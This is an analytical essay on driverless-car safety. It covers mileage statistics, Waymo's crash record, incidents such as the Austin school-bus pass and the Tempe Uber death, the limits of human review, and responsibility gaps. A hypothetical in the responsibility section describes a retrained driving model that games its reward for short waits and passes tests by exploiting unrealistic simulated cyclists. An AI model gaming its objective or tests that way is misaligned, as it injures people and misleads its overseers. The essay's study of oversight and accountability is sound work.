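1. Suppose a car fails with probability F on each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of no failures in n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a small F is very close to e^(−Fn).
2. The larger F is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject a value of F if it would give a clean record less than 5% of the time.
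3. The limit is where e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3.
4. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For Yang and Wang's monitor, which raised no false alarms in 100 drives, it gives a bound of 3%, close to the 3.6% from their slightly stricter method.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion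 miles.

In 2016 these figures showed that nobody could prove a driverless car safe by test-driving it. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months. At that rate, it would still need more than 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles.

All this assumes that the car stays the same, but its software changes with each release. At today's pace, a release that lasts eight weeks, roughly as long as the faulty one of August 2025 was on most of the fleet, covers about 32 million miles. The table shows what could be detected over that distance. The injury rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in its cities, and the death rate is the national one above.

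| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 32 million miles at that rate | Chance of seeing none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 121 | Practically zero |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| Death | 0.011 | 0.35 | 71% |

One release's record can show fairly quickly that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, but not that it causes fewer deaths. A release three times as deadly as the average driver would still have a 35% chance of finishing its eight weeks without killing anyone.

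Two assumptions in the derivation matter even more for errors that cause no crash. The first is that every mile is a fresh test, but a fault in how the cars respond to school buses can't appear in the summer holidays, however many miles the fleet drives. The second is that every failure gets counted. People do notice deaths, but if checks detect only one illegal pass in ten, 32 million miles with no detected passes provide only as much evidence as 3.2 million fully checked miles. That record is compatible with up to 30 illegal passes.

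### Waymo's crash record

For crashes that do get counted, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars do better than human drivers. Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

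Waymo's data for the comparison with human drivers come from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of fault. The data for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

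It also scales up the human injury figure, because a national estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The reduction in crashes in which an airbag went off is also 82%, and that figure has no such correction.

The cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. They do worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, partly because a careful car can still be hit from behind. Jang reports that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck.

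IIHS independently reached a similar result. Its researchers took the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

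The results for single cities vary much more. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but I wouldn't rely much on any one city's number.

Both studies rely on reports that Waymo wrote. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the other party makes them. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for those in recent cars. The second comparison addresses the concern that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones.

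Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with injuries. That seems a good answer. Empty cars probably make the drop in injury crashes look a little larger than it is, but they can't explain most of it.

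The comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't report deaths separately, because Waymo has driven too little so far to compare either. The human average includes drunk and half-asleep drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also counts only crashes, so Waymo's illegal passes of school buses in Austin were recorded as safe driving.

### Safe miles on earlier software

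Koopman objected to mileage as evidence because the school bus fault arose in new software, so the safe miles before it were driven by different software. Waymo replies that its recent miles outnumber the old ones because the fleet keeps growing, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for firm conclusions. It adds that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic brakes from several carmakers. The review before deployment separately assesses whether a particular release is safe. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), this review applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates as to the first driverless cars.

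Waymo's pooled figure would be very slow to reveal a bad software release. From April through June 2026, the fleet added 50.7 million miles, or 19% of the total. If injury crashes had doubled in those three months, the reported reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 79%. The figure is still some evidence about the next release, because it measures how well Waymo's whole process of building and approving software has worked so far, and a process that has produced many good releases will probably produce another.

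The same three months on their own would have shown the problem clearly. At the usual rate, they would contain about 34 injury crashes. Chance alone would rarely push that above 48, while a doubled rate would give 68. Waymo therefore now has enough injury data to publish the rate for each quarter, or even each major release.

Outsiders can already do a crude version of this by subtracting one update from the next. Waymo's totals imply 3 crashes with serious injuries by March and still 3 by June, so the newest 50.7 million miles seem to have added none, though some police reports may still be missing. Human drivers would have had about 11 over the same distance. This is good evidence about recent software, but it reveals little about deaths or rare situations. For those, the safety argument depends on pre-release tests, whose thresholds Waymo doesn't publish.

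### When is a collision an error?

People may not recognise an error even when they see it, although this section has so far assumed that they can. A collision in Santa Monica, California, illustrates that even full video of a crash may not show whether there was an error.

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it was driving at 17 mph past five cars queuing at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

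Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Five days later NHTSA opened an investigation that applied a different standard. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around.

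Waymo's model compares how well different drivers would have braked from 17 mph, while NHTSA's question is largely about that speed. Rough arithmetic shows how different these questions are. Over a fixed distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed, in this case at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point at anything below about 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. At 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet back, there might have been no collision. This is not a reconstruction of the crash, since it assumes constant braking and a child who appears at the same distance.

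Waymo tests its automated driving system against a model human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), who is sober and already looking at the danger. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the system must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding collisions and injuries in simulated conflicts that another road user starts. NIEON's response time is based on data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and it gets longer when the danger takes longer to become apparent. Waymo can make the test stricter by giving NIEON a faster response, much like choosing a quicker percentile of the population.

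That choice can determine the conclusion. In Santa Monica, assuming equally hard braking, about 0.3 seconds of extra response time would explain the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph.

Regulators use a similar model driver. UN Regulation 157, the first international rule for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a trip, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" would have avoided it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the answer depends on the driver model, how the scenario is described in numbers, and what counts as a pass. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimated likelihood that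 such a driver could not have avoided the collision, but leaves open whether its driver model is the right one. In 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* still listed what a competent human can prevent as a research topic.

These driver models describe skill in an emergency better than care beforehand. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes the two terms in "careful and competent". Competence is the ability to handle a critical situation, and care is noticing a risk in time. It is harder to set a level for care, because a driver who is too careful can hold up traffic.

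*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes scoring ordinary driving too, against a list of behaviours that draws on the UK Highway Code. It also found no solid proposal for monitoring whether driverless cars follow the rules of the road after a regulator approves them.

The errors an automatic check finds depend on the standard it uses. A Critic that compared the car's braking with NIEON's would rate the car's response in the Santa Monica collision a success. One that checked whether the car was driving carefully might flag it for passing that queue at 17 mph on every school morning, including those when no child stepped out.

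## Would a human check on each decision catch the errors?

Onboard monitors and the Critic stand in for a person who approves each decision. A human reviewer would catch some errors but would also reject some correct decisions. If a system is already accurate, even a few mistaken rejections can outnumber the errors a reviewer catches.

### When review does more harm than good

Suppose a system makes one error in every 1,000 decisions. A reviewer sees each decision before it takes effect and catches and corrects 80% of the errors. The reviewer also overrides a fraction r of the correct decisions, and each of these overrides does as much harm as an error by the system.

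1. In 1,000 decisions the system makes one error on average, so the reviewer removes 0.8 errors.
2. The other 999 decisions are correct, so the reviewer adds 999 × r errors.
3. The two amounts are equal when r = 0.8/999, or about 0.08%.

A reviewer who wrongly overrides more than about one correct decision in 1,250 therefore does more harm than good. A reviewer who wrongly overrode 1% of correct decisions would add about ten errors per 1,000 decisions while removing 0.8. The limit becomes stricter as the system becomes more accurate.

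| System's error rate | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review still helps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 124 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,249 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125,000 |

A reviewer who improves an early version of a system can thus make a later version worse without working any differently.

Review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. An operator can test this by examining a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed.

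An error by the system and a needless override rarely do equal harm, though. If the error does 100 times as much harm, the limit in the example rises from 0.08% to 8%, and review is worthwhile even if only about one override in 100 is right. A needless override may do that little harm if it makes a car wait a few seconds, but not if it sends the car forward.

### Decisions too fast to approve

Waymo's remote assistance shows how long it takes to consult a person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. The round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to respond. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, a car covers 7 to 12 feet in that time.

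An exchange between a car and a remote agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average, Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). If it takes two seconds, a car at 17 mph travels 50 feet in that time. Waymo also wrote that it doesn't intend the car's requests for assistance to help avoid collisions. In Santa Monica, the NTSB reports, a remote agent contacted 911 after a Waymo car had hit a child.

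Closed-loop systems can also make far too many decisions for people to check each one. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Together the cars drove 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an average of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. If each car made ten decisions a second, each agent would have to approve 170 decisions a second.

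Agents could approve larger units, such as a whole turn, but the approval would not cover a cyclist who appears halfway through. A safety driver in the car avoids the network delay and can interrupt at any moment, but only if they are watching.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. According to the NTSB, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route.

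| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that it can no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Does not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only soften a crash | Looks up |
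| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Phone records show that Vasquez was streaming a television show. The car first detected Herzberg from roughly 350 feet away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed a little under 200 feet to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the human check in this case did not fail for lack of time.

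The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching a machine less closely because it usually works. As a machine becomes more accurate, its reviewer sees fewer errors. If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks one decision a minute, the reviewer sees an error about every 17 hours of checking, or roughly every two working days. If the system were ten times as accurate, the reviewer would see one about once a month.

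The 80% in the calculation can therefore fall as the reviewer's attention fades. If it falls to 20%, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overrides one correct decision in 5,000. The Tempe crash can't show how quickly attention fades, because it is a single case and the operator was streaming a show, which is a more serious lapse than letting one's mind wander.

The NTSB also found that Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It could check recordings of its operators' behaviour, but rarely did. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. A company could also stage occasional errors under safe conditions to give its operators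 practice and to measure how many errors they catch.

Waymo's remote agents answer a request from a car and then return to a pool to wait for the next one, rather than watching one car for hours in case something goes wrong. This avoids one cause of complacency, but agents can help only when the software sends a request, and it may never send one if it classifies a closed freeway lane as open with high confidence.

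### A wrong answer in Austin

A Waymo car sent a request to a human before it passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB says the car, coming the other way on a clear morning, was the first vehicle to stop. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

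The car had been right to stop, so the human check turned a correct action into an error. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause in its account of 3 March, which doesn't describe what the agent saw. The prompt may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, raises the question of whether the agent saw an outdated picture or lacked a US driving licence. Neither seems likely to explain the agent's answer. The usual delay to Waymo's US centres is a fraction of a second, and the bus had been stopped long enough for four cars to pass. The Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines.

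All seven companies assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The protection probably works better when the car can check the advice against its own sensors, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the software had requested information about the bus, presumably because its own reading was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. It also needed a reliable answer, because Waymo's November fix had not ended the software's mistakes at school buses.

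Outsiders can't tell how typical the wrong answer was. Markey asked the seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That's a fair objection, but Markey also asked how often human input changed a car's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure as confidential too. The company logs every interaction and grades agents on correctness, so it could publish how often their answers prevented an error and how often they caused one.

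### Late answers in San Francisco

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, the main problem with the human check was delay. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing a dark junction waited there until an agent handled the request.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
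| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above their usual volume, and agents take longer to respond |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a misreading of the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

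By Waymo's account, requests for confirmation were one cause of the blocked streets, but it is unclear how much they contributed. Waymo says waiting cars stayed at dark junctions in "a subset of cases", and that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary traffic or by other drivers' erratic behaviour. Even if all the stops had happened at dark junctions, they would amount to less than a quarter of the more than 7,000 crossings the fleet completed that day.

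In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that communications might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. The last explanation best fits Waymo's account. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Management and software failures are hard to separate here, because Waymo had designed the software to wait for an agent.

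Long delays build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. Cars stuck behind those waiting for an answer may then send requests too.

After the human check failed, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It also now gives its cars information about power cuts, and one effect is that they request human confirmation less often.

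Smith also questions whether a car belongs at Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. He thinks Level 3, at which the system can depend on a human response, would arguably be more accurate.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

Vasquez and the remote agents could all loosely be called humans in the loop, but they had very different powers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements by how a person's answers can change the result. It uses the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, which is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (here, a human), and continue with the answer.

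A query counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, so a program that collects a person's opinion and then ignores it has not made one. The paper illustrates its three main arrangements with software that plans a car journey.

| Arrangement | The human's part | Route planning |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Answers no real queries, and can only let the machine finish or stop it | Accepts or rejects a single route |
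| Endpoint action | Answers one real query, and the answer is the final result | Chooses from several finished routes |
| Involved interaction | Answers several real queries, with more computation in between | Helps to decide when to travel, where to stop and what to prioritise |

In trivial monitoring, the human can prevent the harm from going ahead with a bad plan but can't correct the plan. In endpoint action, the human can choose a better option if the machine has offered one. In involved interaction, the human can correct the plan while the machine is still working on it.

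The formal categories describe what a person could do in principle, but how much they can do in practice depends on how the machine presents its questions. Chiodo and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no questions could be replaced by one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options. That list has about a million options, too many for a person to compare, even though the same person could answer the 20 questions.

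Chiodo and colleagues recommend aiming for more than trivial monitoring, and see the most potential for safety in involved interaction. Austin is a reason for caution, because the agent there was answering a real query in the paper's sense, and the answer could cause an error as well as prevent one. A person who could only stop the car could not have sent it past the bus. More human involvement makes a system safer only if the person's answers are good enough. Chiodo and colleagues don't assume that they will be, and list fatigue, poor interfaces and lack of time among the ways such arrangements fail.

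Chiodo and colleagues' classification of the Tempe car as trivial monitoring is debatable. They argue that Vasquez, the operator, could intervene but could not change the system's decisions in more complex ways. Yet she could have taken the wheel and steered around Herzberg, the pedestrian, which is more than stopping a computation. The arrangement did make it hard for her to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues note that Uber expected operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, without touching either, because touching them would end self-driving mode.

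### The moral crumple zone

A human check that prevents few errors can still affect who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The person shields the system and its maker from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on her work, warn that a faulty system can stay in use as a result.

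The prosecution after the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB had named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash.

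However, she was not simply a scapegoat, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for people who were seriously negligent, but add that designers must still guard against such negligence. Blaming her alone would also leave out the managers who removed the second operator and had far longer than six seconds to consider that decision.

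The agent in Austin would fit Elish's idea better, because the agent had only seconds to answer a question that the software had framed. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns. Retraining may improve the agent's next answer, but it would not make the question clearer or stop a car from relying on a single reply.

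### Where a human check works

The case for human checks is much stronger when decisions are slow, few and reversible. Burn Navigator, the advisory system for patients with severe burns, recommends a new infusion rate about once an hour. A clinician has time to think about each one and can look at the patient as well as the screen. If a blocked catheter makes urine output seem low, the software may recommend more fluid, but a nurse at the bedside can find the blockage. If the clinician wrongly rejects a recommendation, another follows an hour later, so the mistake usually does little harm.

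Irreversible decisions need approval most, provided that waiting for it is safe. A car stopped at a school bus can wait until the stop arms fold in, so a remote agent could be allowed to keep it there but not to send it past on a single answer. Requiring a second agent to agree would help only to a limited extent, because both would see the same pictures. At a dark junction, waiting itself causes harm, so the car needs either a prompt answer or the ability to cross without one.

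For human checks to work, the number of decisions also has to stay low in the worst hour, not just on average. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. That should prevent a gradual overload, but a sudden power cut also affects cars already on the road.

Approving a software release meets these conditions better than approving a turn. Waymo's Safety Board can spend days on a release, and the company can often reinstall the previous version if the new one has problems. If the board rejects a good release, the fleet usually keeps its old software for a few more weeks, whereas a bad release can put the same fault in thousands of cars. The board could therefore reject several good releases for every bad one it stops and still do more good than harm, unless one of the rejected releases would have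 fixed a dangerous fault.

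## Can anyone be responsible for an error that no person decided on?

When a safety board approves a release, it lets the cars make millions of decisions that no person will see. In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi company retrains its driving model and rewards it for short waits as well as safe driving. The new version learns to edge out past parked vans to get a better view. No engineer wrote this behaviour. The version passes every test because the simulated cyclists swerve around the car more readily than real ones would. Three weeks after the release, a car edges out in front of a cyclist, who falls and breaks her leg.

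Most people would hold a human driver responsible for this manoeuvre, but here nobody chose it. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an article about machines that learn while they work. The argument runs as follows:

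1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers of a machine that learns in use can neither predict nor control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator can't control it either, because the machine acts too fast to supervise or has information that the operator lacks.
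4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but not that the lift will collect this passenger.

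The argument also assumes that the machine can't be responsible. Most writers agree, including Sparrow, who applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. According to Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sparrow's reason is that a machine cannot suffer from punishment. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) defends the minority view that it can be responsible.

A responsibility gap requires both learning (step 2) and the absence of human validation of each decision (step 3). The RenalGuard pump acts without approval, but its makers know what its fixed rule will do. An advisory tool that its maker refits every year may surprise the maker, but a clinician still decides whether to follow it. A Level 4 car has neither a fixed rule that its makers can predict nor a person who approves each decision. Matthias considered having an expert check every output but rejected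 the idea, arguing that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available.

Robotaxis fit step 2 only partly. Matthias worried most about machines that keep changing in use, because no test can fully check what they have learned. A robotaxi's software stays fixed between releases, so the company can test the exact version that will drive on the road. But nobody can tell how a neural network will behave by inspecting its parameters, and tests reveal only the behaviour they happen to trigger. Because of these limits, the company in the constructed case missed the danger.

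### Foreseeing the kind of error

The engineers could have foreseen that a retrained model might misjudge cyclists, though not this particular collision. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) explains that the same distinction arises in criminal negligence, where a court may ask whether the accused should have foreseen the specific course of events or only a general risk of harm. The choice matters especially for driving, which always involves some risk.

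Matthias anticipated this reply, writing that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but that a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not rule out errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. This standard seems too strict, because a surgeon can't rule out errors either, and we still ask whether the operation was a reasonable risk.

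A very general prediction of harm doesn't justify blame. Everyone knows that a large fleet of self-driving cars will eventually hurt someone, however careful the company is. Foresight counts for more when it is specific enough to act on. An engineer who knows that models sometimes exploit unrealistic behaviour in a simulator has a reason to compare simulated cyclists with real ones. If the company skipped that comparison, it can hardly claim that a collision with a cyclist was unpredictable.

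If the company made the comparison as well as anyone knew how, it has a much better excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) compares this to the case of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure.

The excuse that no one could have foreseen the error also stops applying soon after the first accident. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so any of them could make the same error. If the company finds the cause and leaves that version on the road, it can foresee the next injury. Even if Waymo could not have predicted its cars' first school bus violation in September 2025, that does not excuse the violations in November, after its engineers had found the cause.

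### Choosing to release

Nobody decided that the car should edge out in front of the cyclist, but the board did decide to release the software. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) points to a similar decision to reject the claim that nobody has control. In his main example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

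Himmelreich says that a person controls an outcome if it would occur in every relevantly similar situation where they gave a certain order, and would not occur if they didn't give it. By this test, the commander doesn't control whether these particular soldiers die, because in a similar situation the drone might have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether a drone that might bomb the wrong people is in the air, so Himmelreich concludes that the commander is responsible for imposing that risk.

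To show that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility, Himmelreich imagines a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies but is obviously responsible. Since the killer also has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue of a climber, in which both the climber and a ranger die. The commander must answer for the decision to take the risk, but deserves blame only if that decision was reckless or negligent.

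The safety board is in much the same position as the rescue commander. It controlled whether cars with the new software drove among cyclists, though not whether this cyclist got hurt. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm, even though they can't predict it.

However, Himmelreich limits his claim to cases in which deploying the system carries a risk of harm and not deploying it carries none. A safety board rarely has a risk-free option. The old release has faults too, and if the company stops its service, some passengers will drive themselves. The board chooses which risks people face, so it has to explain why it preferred the new release's risks to those of the alternatives.

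Himmelreich's argument also leaves out knowledge, which Matthias requires for responsibility along with control. The board didn't know that the cars would edge out, but it still has to answer for approving the release on the evidence it had. Whether it deserves blame depends on how good that evidence was.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, question whether knowledge and control are the right focus. They cite findings from cognitive science that people often lack full knowledge of, and control over, what they are doing. If responsibility required both in full, human drivers would often escape it too. This is a good objection to a very strict version of step 1, but a weaker one to an ordinary version, because a driver usually has at least some chance to notice a cyclist and brake.

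### Many hands

In a variation on the case, one engineer knows that the reward heavily penalises waiting, and another knows that the simulated cyclists give way too readily. Neither knows what the other knows. Each fact looks harmless alone, but anyone who knew both could have predicted the danger.

This is the problem of many hands, in which the members of an organisation jointly cause a harm although none is individually to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before machine learning. AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and making their combined effect harder to predict.

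Nyholm thinks we can usually find the responsible people if we stop treating a self-driving car as an independent agent. The car acts in collaboration with humans, who set its goals and supervise it. He suggests asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who can best monitor it, and who understands how it works.

De Jong (2019) objects in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that the answers may point to different people. The owner of a self-driving car may tell it to go to the grocery store while a software company determines the route. The two have hardly been working together, and if the car crashes on the way, it is unclear which of them is more responsible.

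This objection is weaker for a robotaxi fleet. The company owns, monitors and updates the cars and sets their driving style, while the passenger only picks a destination. The company is the answer to all of Nyholm's questions, although responsibility within it may be spread across five departments.

Himmelreich notes that some philosophers think an organised group can be responsible in its own right, so the company itself might be held responsible. This works well for the problem of many hands, where the relevant knowledge is scattered among employees. In the case of the two engineers, the company had all the information it needed to predict the collision, and could have organised its work so that they shared what they knew. Corporate responsibility works less well when an error is a real surprise. In the original case, nobody knew that the simulated cyclists were unrealistic, so the company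 was no better able to predict the collision than its staff were.

According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), the philosopher List suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility much as organisations do. But a company can pay, apologise and change its procedures, while a driving model can do none of these unless people arrange it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people who attribute too much agency to AI may excuse a harm by saying that "the system decided". In the cyclist's case, a board that had approved the release could use this excuse to avoid blame.

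### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to walk away and say the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

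Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. In the constructed case, this covers the engineers who set the reward, the team that built the simulator, the testers, the board and probably the executives. Each is answerable for the whole injury, because answerability can't be divided.

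Nobody can question all these people in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener's own account offers a partial solution, because he accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. Starting with the board would not be arbitrary, since every release needs its approval.

Kiener argues that people in a suitable position can also take responsibility simply by declaring it. The strongest objection is that saying "I am responsible" can't make it true. He replies that these people were already answerable, and the declaration only allows others to single them out without injustice.

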